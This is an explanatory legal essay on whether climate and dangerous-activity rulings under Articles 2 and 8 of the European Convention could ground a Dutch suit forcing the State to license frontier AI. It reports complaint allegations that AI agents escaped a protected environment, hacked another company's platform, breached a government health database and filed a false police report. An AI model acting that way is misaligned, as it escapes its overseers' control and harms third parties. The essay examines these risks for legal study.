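# Future-harm rights rulings as models for suits over government failure to regulate frontier AI

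## What a claim against a state over future AI harm would have to show

Since 2015, courts in Europe and several international courts have held that a state can violate fundamental rights, or breach international law, by doing too little about harm that is largely in the future. Most of these rulings concern climate change. The claimants generally sought orders making governments cut emissions faster, not compensation, and some of them succeeded. Lawyers have since begun to ask whether the same reasoning would oblige a government to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them.

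*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the human right to life requires states to regulate against the risk of human extinction from AI, if the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay where harm may be serious or irreversible. The paper observes that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction but generally accept that the probability is above zero. However, governments have long disputed whether the precautionary principle is binding law or only a guide to policy, and a human rights court could accept it as law and still decline to read it into the right to life.

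Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a duty in international law is not enough on its own to bring a case. Someone must be entitled to sue, a court must have jurisdiction over the state, and there must be something specific the court can order.

### Suing a company and suing a state

The more familiar kind of AI lawsuit is brought against a company over harm that has already happened. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) gives the example of a father who sued Google for wrongful death, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. To win damages, a claimant like this has to show that the company acted wrongfully, that somebody was injured, and that the wrongful act caused the injury.

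Almost all of this changes when the defendant is a state and the harm has not happened yet. The state did not build or release the model, so the complaint is about an omission, and the claimant must first establish that the law required the state to act. Because there is no injury to examine, the evidence concerns mechanisms and probabilities, and much of it comes from experts who disagree. The claimant also wants an order requiring the government to act, rather than money. Judges are wary of giving such orders because parliament and ministers ordinarily decide how to regulate an industry.

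Who the defendant is and whether the harm has already occurred are separate questions. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI companies from developing or deploying new models. That suit concerns future harm, but its defendants are companies. Four days later, California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's models, according to *Californië klaagt OpenAI aan om AI-veiligheid* (Nieuws.nl, 2026). In that case, the state is the claimant.

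### The Convention and the courts that apply it

In Europe, the natural basis for a claim against a state is the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention), a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is larger than the European Union and separate from it. The most relevant articles are Article 2, which provides that everyone's right to life "shall be protected by law", and Article 8, which guarantees respect for private and family life and for the home. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) has for decades applied Article 8 to pollution that damages people's health or makes their homes hard to live in.

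Both articles forbid the state to do certain things, such as killing people without justification or searching their homes at will. They also create positive obligations, which are duties to act to protect a right, including against private parties. In an early example, Johanna Airey could not afford a lawyer to obtain a legal separation from her husband. The Strasbourg Court held in 1979 that Ireland had violated the Convention, although no official had done anything to her. The judges said that a state sometimes "cannot simply remain passive". A claim that a government must regulate AI developers would also rest on a positive obligation, but the stakes are far larger and the harm is far less certain.

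A state's positive obligation to protect life usually arises only when the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk, and courts disagree about how near in time the danger must be. The duty generally requires due diligence, meaning that the state must make proper efforts to prevent the harm, and judges assess its conduct whether or not the harm occurs. The Strasbourg Court also leaves each state a margin of appreciation, or latitude in choosing how to meet its duties, so in practice a claimant can more easily persuade judges that a government has done too little than that it must adopt one particular measure.

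An argument about AI would draw mainly on four climate rulings. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order that the Dutch State cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In *Neubauer* (2021), the German Constitutional Court held that Germany's climate statute violated fundamental rights because it postponed so many emissions cuts until after 2030 that severe restrictions of freedom might then become unavoidable. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had breached Article 8 by failing to adopt an adequate legal framework on climate change in good time. In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that this can include regulating private companies.

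These rulings differ in legal force. A judgment of the Strasbourg Court binds only the state that lost, but courts in the other 45 member states generally follow its reading of the Convention, because a state that ignores it can expect to lose in Strasbourg later. Complainants must also try their own national courts first. A group of Portuguese children who went straight to Strasbourg over climate change lost in 2024 partly because they had not done so. The German Constitutional Court interprets the German constitution, so courts elsewhere may find its reasoning persuasive but need not follow it. An advisory opinion states the law authoritatively but does not order anyone to act. For a claimant in the Netherlands, *Urgenda* is the closest precedent, and Dutch judges will check it against the Strasbourg case law. *Urgenda* does not formally bind lower Dutch courts in later cases, but they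 rarely depart from the Supreme Court.

### What the harm would be

"Catastrophic" here means harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of services that people need to stay alive. Public discussion centres on two possible causes. One is loss of human control, where AI systems act in ways their developers did not intend and cannot stop. The other is misuse, where a model gives people the help they need to make a biological weapon, or to attack hospitals and power grids on a scale they could not have managed alone. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement by one of the claimants in the San Francisco suit, names bioweapons and cyberattacks as the harms at issue.

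Some of this is no longer hypothetical. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened the same suit, describes how in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The complaint also lists an agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and another that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could take such incidents as evidence that developers do not reliably control their systems. They are much weaker evidence of future mass deaths, and a claimant would have to show how such failures of control could lead to them.

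Druzin and colleagues write about human extinction, but a claim under Article 2 does not need to allege it, because the article already covers a danger to the lives of people in one city. Pleading extinction invites a dispute over a probability that nobody knows how to measure. An engineered outbreak or a long power failure resembles hazards that governments already regulate, such as those in laboratories and chemical plants. It would probably be wiser to plead those first and present extinction as the most extreme risk.

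### Existing suits against states

A limited search of English, Dutch and German coverage up to early December 2026 found no suit asking a court to order a state to regulate the catastrophic risks of frontier AI. The search could have missed a filing in a lower court or in another language.

The nearest case, from India, addressed a different problem: the government's own use of AI. Narendra Kumar Goswami, an advocate, asked the Supreme Court to make the government set up an expert committee on binding AI guidelines, audit the AI systems that public bodies use in welfare and policing, and take steps towards legislation. According to Press Trust of India's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026), the judges began the hearing on 13 August by asking him what they could do. "We are not experts," they said, calling the issue highly technical and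 a matter of policy. They closed the case without giving an opinion on its merits and asked the authorities to consider his suggestions. The court also turned away a petition for a right to protect one's thoughts and decisions from manipulation by algorithms, calling the matter important but leaving it to the government, as Roy reported in *Supreme Court refuses to entertain plea for safeguards against algorithmic manipulation*.

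Neither outcome has authority in Europe, and the first settled no question of law. But they show how a court can dispose of such a claim without ruling on rights, and a Dutch or German government would ask its judges to do the same.

Other recent actions fall outside the category. Euronews' *Does AI breach human rights?* (2026) covers lawyers who are using human rights to hold OpenAI accountable for climate damage. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, attorneys are cautious about whether anyone can sue to stop an AI disaster before it happens.

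People who want governments to act on AI have mostly gone to politicians. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister in September 2026 to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. In December, organisations and experts complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that the same government had missed the November deadline for answering a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and effective remedies, so the letter is of limited use on catastrophic risk. The September refusal would be more useful to a claimant's lawyers, because a government that has considered a warning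 and rejected the proposed response can hardly say later that nobody warned it.

### The example claim

With no real case to examine, a hypothetical one has to do. Call it the example claim.

An association under Dutch law has several thousand members living in the Netherlands, and its purpose under its statutes is to protect people in the country from catastrophic harm by AI. It sues the State of the Netherlands, but no AI company, in the District Court of The Hague. It contends that the State knows of the risks from loss of control and from biological and cyber attacks, and has violated Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention by failing to take reasonable measures against them. It also contends that this failure is a wrongful act under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, the general provision on civil wrongs, which was also a basis of the claim in *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*.

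The association asks the court to order the State to bring a licensing system into force within eighteen months. It does not seek damages. The system would require a licence to train a frontier AI model in the Netherlands or offer one to users there. A licence could be granted only after an independent body had tested the model for the dangers just named.

The details are invented, but the demand is close to one that campaigners already make. In its petition *AI voor mensen, niet voor techmiljardairs!* (2026), WeMove Europe asks the European Union's institutions and member states to make companies prove their most powerful systems safe by design before building or releasing them. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, though it does not require a licence. The State's lawyers would argue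 that this is enough, and perhaps also that European law leaves the Netherlands little room to add to it.

The Netherlands is a favourable place to bring the example claim. Dutch law lets associations sue on behalf of a general interest, and Dutch judges apply the Convention directly and have already ordered the State to do more about one long-term danger, climate change. If the claim fails there, it is unlikely to succeed in most other countries.

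To win, the association has to establish six things, and failure on any of them is enough to lose.

1. It needs a legal basis, which is a rule that a Dutch court can apply against the State. Articles 2 and 8 are the obvious candidates, but the association would be asking judges to extend case law on factories, natural hazards and climate change to a technology that none of those judgments considered.
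2. The claimant must be entitled to sue. Dutch law is generous to associations. The Strasbourg Court is less so, because it requires victim status, meaning that whoever complains must be personally affected by the alleged breach, and a catastrophe that threatens everybody singles out nobody.
3. The risk must be serious enough, and perhaps near enough, to trigger a duty. Climate claimants could rely on scientific reports that governments had themselves endorsed. For AI, as Druzin and colleagues concede, scientists have reached no consensus on the probability of the worst outcome.
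4. The association must say what conduct the law requires and show that the State falls short of it. In climate cases a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that may still be emitted if warming is to stay below a given limit, gives judges a number to work from. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI.
5. There must be a link between the danger and this defendant. The leading developers are private companies, mostly in the United States and China, so the association has to explain how a Dutch licence would make people in the Netherlands safer from a model trained in California.
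6. The court must have a remedy that it may lawfully give and that the State can carry out. The order in *Urgenda* fixed a result and left the means to the government. The example claim names the means, a licence, and so comes much closer to asking judges to write a statute. The association could ask instead for "adequate regulation" by a certain date, which is easier for a court to grant and much harder for anyone to enforce.

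## The existing duty to protect life from dangerous activities

The association in the example claim could begin its argument without relying on a climate ruling. The Strasbourg Court has held since the 1990s that Article 2 can oblige a state to protect people from dangers that others create, and in cases about industrial sites it has said this duty includes licensing and supervision. The association wants much the same for frontier AI. Its difficulty is that the hazards in those cases were familiar, and the harm had usually begun before anyone sued.

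### From policing to rubbish tips

The usual starting point is *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, and after a series of attacks on the family's property he wounded the boy and killed his father. The family complained that the police had failed to stop him. The Strasbourg Court accepted that the police may have to protect a person from a criminal, but only if they knew, or ought to have known, that this particular person faced a real and immediate risk. It found that the police had never had enough evidence of such a risk, and the family lost on Article 2. The Court added that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and it has repeated this in later cases.

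Nobody could bring the example claim on those terms, because nobody can name the people a future AI disaster would kill. But *Osman* was about policing. In cases about dangerous industrial sites, the Court also examines how the state regulates them.

The European Court of Human Rights set out this duty most fully in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip beside a slum in Istanbul, and the applicant lost nine relatives. Two years earlier, experts had reported to a local court that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion. The city council did nothing in response and opposed a district mayor's request that a court temporarily close the tip.

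The European Court of Human Rights held that the Article 2 duty to protect life extends to "any activity, whether public or not" that may endanger life, and applies with particular force to industries that are dangerous by nature. It rejected Turkey's argument that if Article 2 covered accidents like this one, merely living near an airport or a nuclear power station could amount to a violation. Turkey also denied that the danger had been immediate, but the Court found that the risk of an explosion had existed long before the experts described it, and could only grow while the tip operated unchanged. The explosion came nearly two years after the experts' report, so the Court cannot have used "immediate" to mean that disaster was days away.

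The judgment lists what a state owes people who live with a dangerous activity. The state must have rules suited to that activity and its level of risk, covering its "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision". The rules must compel those in charge to take practical safety measures, and the state must have procedures for finding faults. The public must have enough information to judge the danger. If people die, the state must hold an independent inquiry that can lead to criminal penalties. Turkey had failed in almost all of these duties. The tip had never met the technical standards, nobody supervised it coherently, and the only punishment was two suspended fines worth about €9.70.

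The judges' use of the word "licensing" helps the association's case, but they were describing how to regulate an activity whose danger was beyond serious dispute. They did not say that every risky technology needs a licence.

*Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) extended the duty to natural hazards. Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus, had regular summer mudslides, and one in 1999 damaged its protective dam. Over the next year, a monitoring agency urged the regional government three times to repair the dam or at least set up observation posts, and the head of the district warned of record casualties. No money came until after the mudslides of July 2000, which killed the first applicant's husband. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 2. It said that authorities should have more latitude when they respond to weather, which nobody controls, than when they deal with man-made dangers.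 A government therefore could not excuse itself by comparing AI to a natural disaster. But the court also stressed that the hazard in Tyrnauz was clearly identifiable and kept recurring in one place, neither of which is true of an AI catastrophe.

A state can violate Article 2 even if nobody dies. In *Kolyadenko And Others v Russia* (2012), the operators of a reservoir near Vladivostok released water during exceptionally heavy rain and flooded homes downstream. The applicants survived, but the Court found a violation because their lives had clearly been at risk. It repeated the list of duties from *Öneryıldız*, including licensing and supervision.

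### Acting before the science is settled

In all of these cases the authorities knew what the danger was. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) the danger was less certain. A mining company at Baia Mare used sodium cyanide to extract gold close to people's homes, and in January 2000 a dam failure released contaminated water. A father who lived nearby could not prove that cyanide had made his son's asthma worse. The Court still held, relying on the precautionary principle, that Romania had violated Article 8, because the authorities had neither seriously assessed the risks nor informed the public. Chong (2022), in *The Positive Obligation to Prevent Climate Harm*, describes this as a breach of the precautionary rule, which is too strong, because the breach was of Article 8 and the judges used precaution to help interpret it.

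The European Court of Human Rights went further in January 2025 in *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, which concerns the Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires", an area of ninety municipalities around Naples and Caserta where about 2.9 million people live. For decades criminal groups, businesses and private individuals had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste there. The authorities had known of this since at least the early 1990s, and in 1996 a parliamentary commission told them that cancer rates were rising. The Court found no systematic effort to map the contamination before 2013.

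Italy did not contest that dioxins and heavy metals endanger health, but it argued that no applicant had proved that the pollution caused a particular illness. Earlier right-to-life claims about environmental harm had repeatedly failed for lack of such proof, as Heri (2025) points out in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*. This time the judges did not require it. They defined a "real" risk as one that is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and said that "imminence" involves closeness in both place and time. The residents met both requirements because they had lived for years amid pollution that was still going on.

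On precaution, the Court said that uncertainty about what the waste had done to a given person did not remove the state's duty, because investigating the risk was one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a government could avoid its obligations by not investigating.

The European Court of Human Rights held that Italy should have identified the polluted areas, measured the contamination and managed the risks. Italy should also have studied the effects on health, acted against the dumping and told residents what they were exposed to. The government could choose its methods, but its response had to be timely, systematic and coordinated, and the Court found that it was not. The Court gave Italy two years to introduce a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform.

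The reasoning about investigation is probably the most valuable part of this case law for the association. If the Dutch State argues that nobody knows how dangerous frontier models are, the association can answer that the State has a duty to find out. It also helps that the polluters were private and that most of them operated outside any regulation. But the uncertainty in Italy was narrow. Everyone agreed that the waste was toxic and that people were living among it, and the dispute was about what it had done to each of them. AI experts, by contrast, disagree about whether the worst hazard exists at all. As Heri notes, the Court was also dealing with pollution after decades of inaction, so it had a long record of failure to examine, while a Dutch judge would have a few years of AI policy.

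### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin and colleagues try to bridge that gap with the precautionary principle. Scientists agree that some activities are dangerous. They accept that others might be, but don't know how likely the harm is. They disagree about whether a third group poses any danger, and the paper puts human extinction by AI in this group. It argues that precaution applies even here, and that waiting for proof would be especially unwise because people who lose control of a system more capable than themselves may not get a second chance.

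The Rio Declaration of 1992, a statement of environmental principles adopted at a United Nations conference, contains one of the most influential versions of the precautionary principle. It calls for "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Many environmental treaties contain similar wording. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. The chamber also treated precaution as part of the due diligence that states must exercise once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal said that states must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

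Druzin and colleagues conclude that precaution is a general principle of international law and that it applies to AI. To show that the principle extends beyond the environment, they cite world trade rules on food safety and a European Union judgment that applies it to health and consumer protection. They add that the early environmental declarations were also concerned with human life and health.

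Some lawyers read the precautionary principle as merely permitting caution, which gives a defence to a government that has restricted a product and faces a trade complaint. That reading would be of little use to a claimant. A much more demanding reading would reverse the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that a model was safe before they could sell it. According to the paper, this is logical because developers hold most of the information, but it lacks sufficient international support. The argument requires only that credible signs of grave danger oblige a state to exercise due diligence.

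People can bring complaints about the right to life to courts and other bodies, whereas precaution alone does not establish where they can sue. The right forbids states to take life arbitrarily, but that prohibition binds only the state's own agents, and private companies build most frontier models. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on the positive obligation to protect life, which also covers private activity.

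Their argument must then deal with the *Osman* test, which they think is too restrictive for large and uncertain dangers. They prefer the approach of the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Netherlands has also joined. In General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life, the Committee said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life and can violate the right even if nobody dies. It also endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental damage, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has done. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about rising seas, the Committee considered dangers ten to fifteen years away.

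Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, told the Committee that states have to deal with the causes of a violation, because intervening at the last minute would be too late. Druzin and colleagues add the Strasbourg Court's principle that rights must be practical and effective, and its cases on rubbish tips and reservoirs. They conclude that states must assess the risk that AI will cause human extinction and must legislate against it, with licensing and supervision of the kind required in *Öneryıldız*. If an AI system carried out an attack that fell short of extinction, the state would also have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible. Developers could not use the system's unpredictability as a defence, because they knew about it when they built the system. The paper leaves the design of the regulation to others.

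### Costs and benefits

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulation should wait until regulators know more, because the benefits of AI are substantial and certain, while there is no consensus that the existential danger is real. He draws on Cass Sunstein's warning that a strong version of the precautionary principle can forbid both regulation and inaction.

Druzin and colleagues reply that international law refers to cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest ones that reach a given level of safety, whether or not that level is worth the cost. They also show that Sunstein offers McGinnis little support, because he makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he accepts a large margin of safety under what he calls an Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

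The distinction between cost-effectiveness and cost-benefit analysis would be less useful in court, because somebody still has to choose the level of safety, and the rule against disproportionate burdens requires judges to consider cost anyway. In *Öneryıldız* the judges found that Turkey could have installed a gas-extraction system without diverting excessive resources. A Dutch court would apply the same test to licensing. The State might answer that delaying AI systems that improve medicine would also lead to deaths, and UNESCO does encourage governments to use AI to protect the right to life. McGinnis's advice to wait makes little sense for harm that cannot be undone, but the risk of such harm is a better argument for compulsory testing than for a halt to development.

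### Is precaution binding law?

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained to the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river that forms their border. The court said that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty on the river, but that this did not mean the burden of proof was reversed. The ruling only slightly weakens the argument of Druzin and colleagues, which does not depend on a reversal.

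Other authorities, which the paper mostly leaves to its footnotes, are less favourable to its argument. The appellate judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary rule. In 2007 Arie Trouwborst, a specialist in the subject, concluded that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The law of the sea opinions have since strengthened the principle, but applying them to AI requires an argument by analogy that a court could reasonably reject.

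The association can avoid much of this dispute. In *Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo*, the Strasbourg Court used precaution to interpret the Convention without having to decide whether the principle binds every state in every field. A Dutch judge could do the same. *Cannavacciuolo* is more helpful than the older Strasbourg cases the paper relies on, because in it the Court applied precaution to the right to life.

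The Human Rights Committee offers less support than the paper suggests. Its general comments are influential but do not bind national courts, and the endorsement of precaution in General Comment 36 is about the environment. *Daniel Billy* is worse for the association. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their culture and to private life, family and home. But it rejected their right-to-life claim, partly because the majority thought that ten to fifteen years left Australia time to protect them or, if necessary, move them.

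A Dutch government would quote that. The association's best answer is that the Committee relied on there being time to adapt. If people cannot regain control of an AI system after losing it, protective measures have to be in place beforehand. The association could add that the Dutch Supreme Court interpreted "immediate" more broadly in *Urgenda*.

### Starting from negative rights

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky instead propose that engineers build negative rights, which are prohibitions such as the one on killing, into AI systems as constraints. They also propose that governments use these rights as common ground for international regulation. People who disagree about what AI should achieve can still agree that it must not kill anyone, without first estimating the probability of extinction.

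This proposal is a weak basis for suing a state, however. In international human rights law the prohibition on killing binds governments, so a private developer does not breach it by releasing an unsafe model. A court would still have to find that the state has a positive obligation before ordering it to impose the constraint on companies. It is also unclear whether engineers can build such a constraint reliably. If they cannot, Druzin and colleagues, who cite the proposal, think states must ask whether the AI programmes are compatible with the right to life at all. The proposal would be more useful to the association later, in explaining what a licensing body should test for.

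### Known local hazards and an unprecedented global one

Druzin and colleagues cite *Öneryıldız* and *Kolyadenko* to show that states must act on dangers that have yet to materialise. The duty did arise before the explosion and the flood, but the judges ruled after both events, when they could see what had gone wrong and what would have prevented it. In Tyrnauz, the European Court of Human Rights said, there was "no ambiguity about the scope or the timing" of the necessary work. Nobody can yet specify with the same confidence a measure that would keep a highly capable AI system under human control, so a defendant state would argue that it cannot have breached a duty to do something no expert can describe.

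Location is also a problem, because the people at risk in these cases lived beside a tip, below a dam or in one of ninety listed municipalities, while those at risk from an AI model could live anywhere. *Cannavacciuolo* helps a little, because the Court accepted a danger with countless sources and millions of potential victims. The duty to regulate a dangerous activity also protects the public in general, so the association, unlike the Osman family, need not name individuals at risk. But the Court in *Cannavacciuolo* still required a "real and imminent" risk before Article 2 applied, and it found one because the applicants were already living with the pollution.

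The association would also have to show more than a nonzero probability of catastrophe, although Druzin and colleagues sometimes seem to suggest that this would be enough. Almost any powerful technology carries some risk of catastrophe, and courts have been wary of claims about remote dangers in cases involving nuclear plants and particle colliders. A better test for the association is "plausible indications", a phrase from the law of the sea. The escape of agents from OpenAI's supposedly protected environment in July 2026 is an indication of some kind, though mainly of poor control.

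Misuse fits the existing cases better than loss of control does. Nobody disputes that a released pathogen can kill large numbers of people, just as nobody disputed that dioxins are toxic. It is still unclear how much a frontier model adds to what an attacker could already do, but a government can investigate that with its existing laboratories and experts. The comparison is imperfect because Italians were already breathing the smoke, while nobody in the Netherlands has yet been exposed to an AI-designed disease.

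A duty to investigate is therefore easier to establish than a duty to license. In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court put a comprehensive assessment of the danger first among Italy's obligations. As a fallback, the association could ask the court to order an independent assessment of the biological and cyber risks from frontier models, and publication of any information that would help people protect themselves. A judge could grant that without deciding how dangerous the models are. The State would reply that the European Union's AI Act already makes developers evaluate their models. The parties would then argue over whether a government that relies on developers to test their own products has shown due diligence.

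## Urgenda: using a national civil court to order a government to act

Most of the harm in *Urgenda* still lay decades ahead, unlike in the Strasbourg cases on rubbish tips, mudslides and toxic waste, where it had begun before the judges ruled. The claimants wanted a national court to make their government act before that harm occurred. The case went through the same three Dutch courts that would hear the example claim, and all of them ruled for the claimants.

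### From tort law to human rights

Urgenda, short for "urgent agenda", is a Dutch foundation that campaigns for a sustainable economy. It first asked the government to adopt a stricter climate target. Stein and Castermans explain in *Case Comment—Urgenda v. The State of the Netherlands* that when this failed, Urgenda sued the State in the District Court of The Hague on behalf of itself and 886 individuals. It asked the court to order the State to cut Dutch greenhouse gas emissions by 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent, from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The government was relying on a European Union target of 20 per cent.

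Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code allowed Urgenda to sue. It lets a foundation or association go to court to protect the general interest, or the shared interests of other people, if its statutes make that part of its purpose.

The District Court ruled for Urgenda in June 2015, but held that the foundation could not rely directly on the Convention. Only a victim can complain to the Strasbourg court, and the judges did not regard Urgenda as one. They decided the case under tort law instead. Under Article 6:162 of the Civil Code, breaching an unwritten duty of care is a wrongful act. To decide what that duty required, the judges adapted criteria from a 1965 ruling about a man who fell through an open cellar hatch in a café, including how likely and how serious the harm is, and how burdensome it would be to prevent. Human rights still influenced the outcome, because Dutch courts interpret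 vague standards in national law in line with the country's international obligations. The District Court called this a "reflex effect".

The State appealed on 29 grounds, and Urgenda cross-appealed on the Convention, according to the Climate Case Chart database. In October 2018 the Court of Appeal upheld the order on a different legal basis. It reasoned that people living in the Netherlands can invoke Articles 2 and 8 before a Dutch judge, so an organisation that Dutch law allows to represent them can do so on their behalf. In the court's view, the victim requirement applies only to complaints to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and does not limit who may sue in a Dutch court. The Supreme Court agreed in December 2019.

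The association in the example claim could use this reasoning almost unchanged. Stricter rules on admitting such suits, mainly covering governance, funding and representativeness, took effect in 2020, but judges can relax some of them for public-interest claims that do not seek damages. In 2024 the District Court admitted Greenpeace Netherlands in a climate case about the island of Bonaire. It did not admit eight residents who had sued alongside Greenpeace, because the organisation's claim already covered their interests and they had not shown that they needed separate claims. The association would therefore gain little by adding individual members as claimants.

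The association could fall back on the tort reasoning of the 2015 judgment. That reasoning weighs the likelihood of harm against its severity and does not formally require a real and immediate risk, so a judge who thought the danger from AI fell short of the Convention's threshold could still find a breach of the duty of care. However, the higher courts upheld the order under the Convention instead, so the association would have only one first-instance judgment to support the tort argument.

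### A danger decades away

By the time the case reached the highest court, the State accepted that dangerous climate change threatened the Netherlands, but it denied that Articles 2 and 8 obliged it to respond. It argued that the danger was global and not specific enough.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) started from the usual threshold of a real and immediate risk. It held that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens the people concerned, so Article 2 applies even if the harm may occur only in the longer term. The claimant need not identify future victims, because Articles 2 and 8 can protect the population as a whole. Once such a risk exists, the State must act, though it may choose between suitable measures. This duty applies even when it is uncertain whether the harm will occur, which the court considered consistent with the precautionary principle.

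The court cited *Öneryıldız*, *Budayeva* and *Kolyadenko* to support its reading of Article 2, but they are weaker support than its confident wording suggests. The methane in *Öneryıldız* could have exploded on any day, whereas the worst effects of climate change were not expected for decades. *Taşkın v. Turkey* (2004), which the court cited on Article 8, is closer because the Strasbourg Court applied that article to pollution that might not appear for twenty to fifty years.

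On timing, the older cases suit AI better than they suited climate change. Nobody can say when someone might use a frontier model to make a biological weapon, but it need not be decades away. The association could compare the danger to the Istanbul tip and decline to predict a date. The State's best reply would be the later ruling in *Cannavacciuolo*, which requires the danger to be close in time. Dutch judges must interpret the Convention as Strasbourg does, so the State could argue that the Supreme Court's reading is out of date.

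The association would have more trouble showing that the risk is "real". The Supreme Court said that a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of harm is enough to require measures. The parties in *Urgenda* agreed on the science, including a finding that inadequate climate policy would claim hundreds of thousands of victims in Western Europe in the second half of the century, so the judges never had to decide how small a possibility would suffice. That question would be one of the main disputes in the example claim.

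### How the judges arrived at 25 per cent

A government's duty to act on climate change does not specify how far it must cut emissions. The Supreme Court acknowledged that this is normally a political decision. It said judges could set a minimum only in clear-cut cases, where states and scientists agree widely enough about what is needed.

The judges took this approach from the Strasbourg Court, which looks for "common ground" among states when it interprets the Convention. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about the trade union rights of municipal employees, the Strasbourg Court held that it could take account of international instruments even if the state concerned had not ratified them, provided the instruments showed "common ground in modern societies". A non-binding text can therefore help define a state's binding duties.

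The number came from a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In one of the report's scenarios, which offered a good chance of keeping warming to two degrees, developed countries would cut their emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. Governments endorsed or referred to this range at climate conferences from 2007 to 2015. Their resolutions were not binding, but the Supreme Court of the Netherlands treated them as evidence of a high degree of consensus.

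The State objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group. The judges replied that the climate treaties make each country responsible for its own contribution. The Netherlands also had very high emissions per head, and the government had not explained why it should do less than the group.

The State's own record also weakened its defence. Until 2011 the government had aimed for a 30 per cent cut in emissions. In 2009 a minister told parliament that developed countries had to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent to stay on a credible track towards the two-degree goal. The government later lowered its target without giving a scientific reason. It told the courts that it could catch up after 2020, but when it had to show how, it offered little more than an assurance that there were "certainly possibilities". At the Court of Appeal's request, it calculated that its own later targets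 implied a 28 per cent cut for 2020. The Supreme Court concluded that 25 per cent was the absolute minimum.

Nothing comparable exists for AI. But the association could argue that common ground does not have to be a number, since in *Demir and Baykara* it concerned the rights of public employees. If enough governments agreed that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, a Dutch judge might treat testing as the minimum that Articles 2 and 8 require. However, the best evidence of such agreement is probably the AI Act's rules on evaluation, which already apply in the Netherlands and do not require a licence.

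The State's past statements on AI are also less damaging than the minister's letter of 2009. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the Netherlands and 27 other countries acknowledged that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This would help prove that the government knew of the danger, but the declaration gives no likelihood of harm and commits no one to a particular measure. The letter was so useful to Urgenda because a minister had said what was necessary and the government then did less. The association's lawyers should look in Dutch policy papers for a similar admission, such as a minister calling independent testing essential before the government decided not to require it.

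Even without an admission, the association could rely on how the courts treated the State's failure to explain its policy. The Supreme Court cited Strasbourg case law that requires a government to justify its policy with detailed data when some people bear a heavy burden for everyone else. It then held the lack of an explanation against the State several times. The association could demand the risk assessment behind Dutch AI policy. If the State had none, or had relied entirely on what developers told it, a judge could find a lack of due diligence without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. That finding would support the fallback order for an independent assessment, but not an order for a licence.

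### A small share of a global problem

The State also argued that the Netherlands produced only a small part of the world's emissions, that the extra cuts would have no measurable effect on global temperature, and that other countries would go on polluting.

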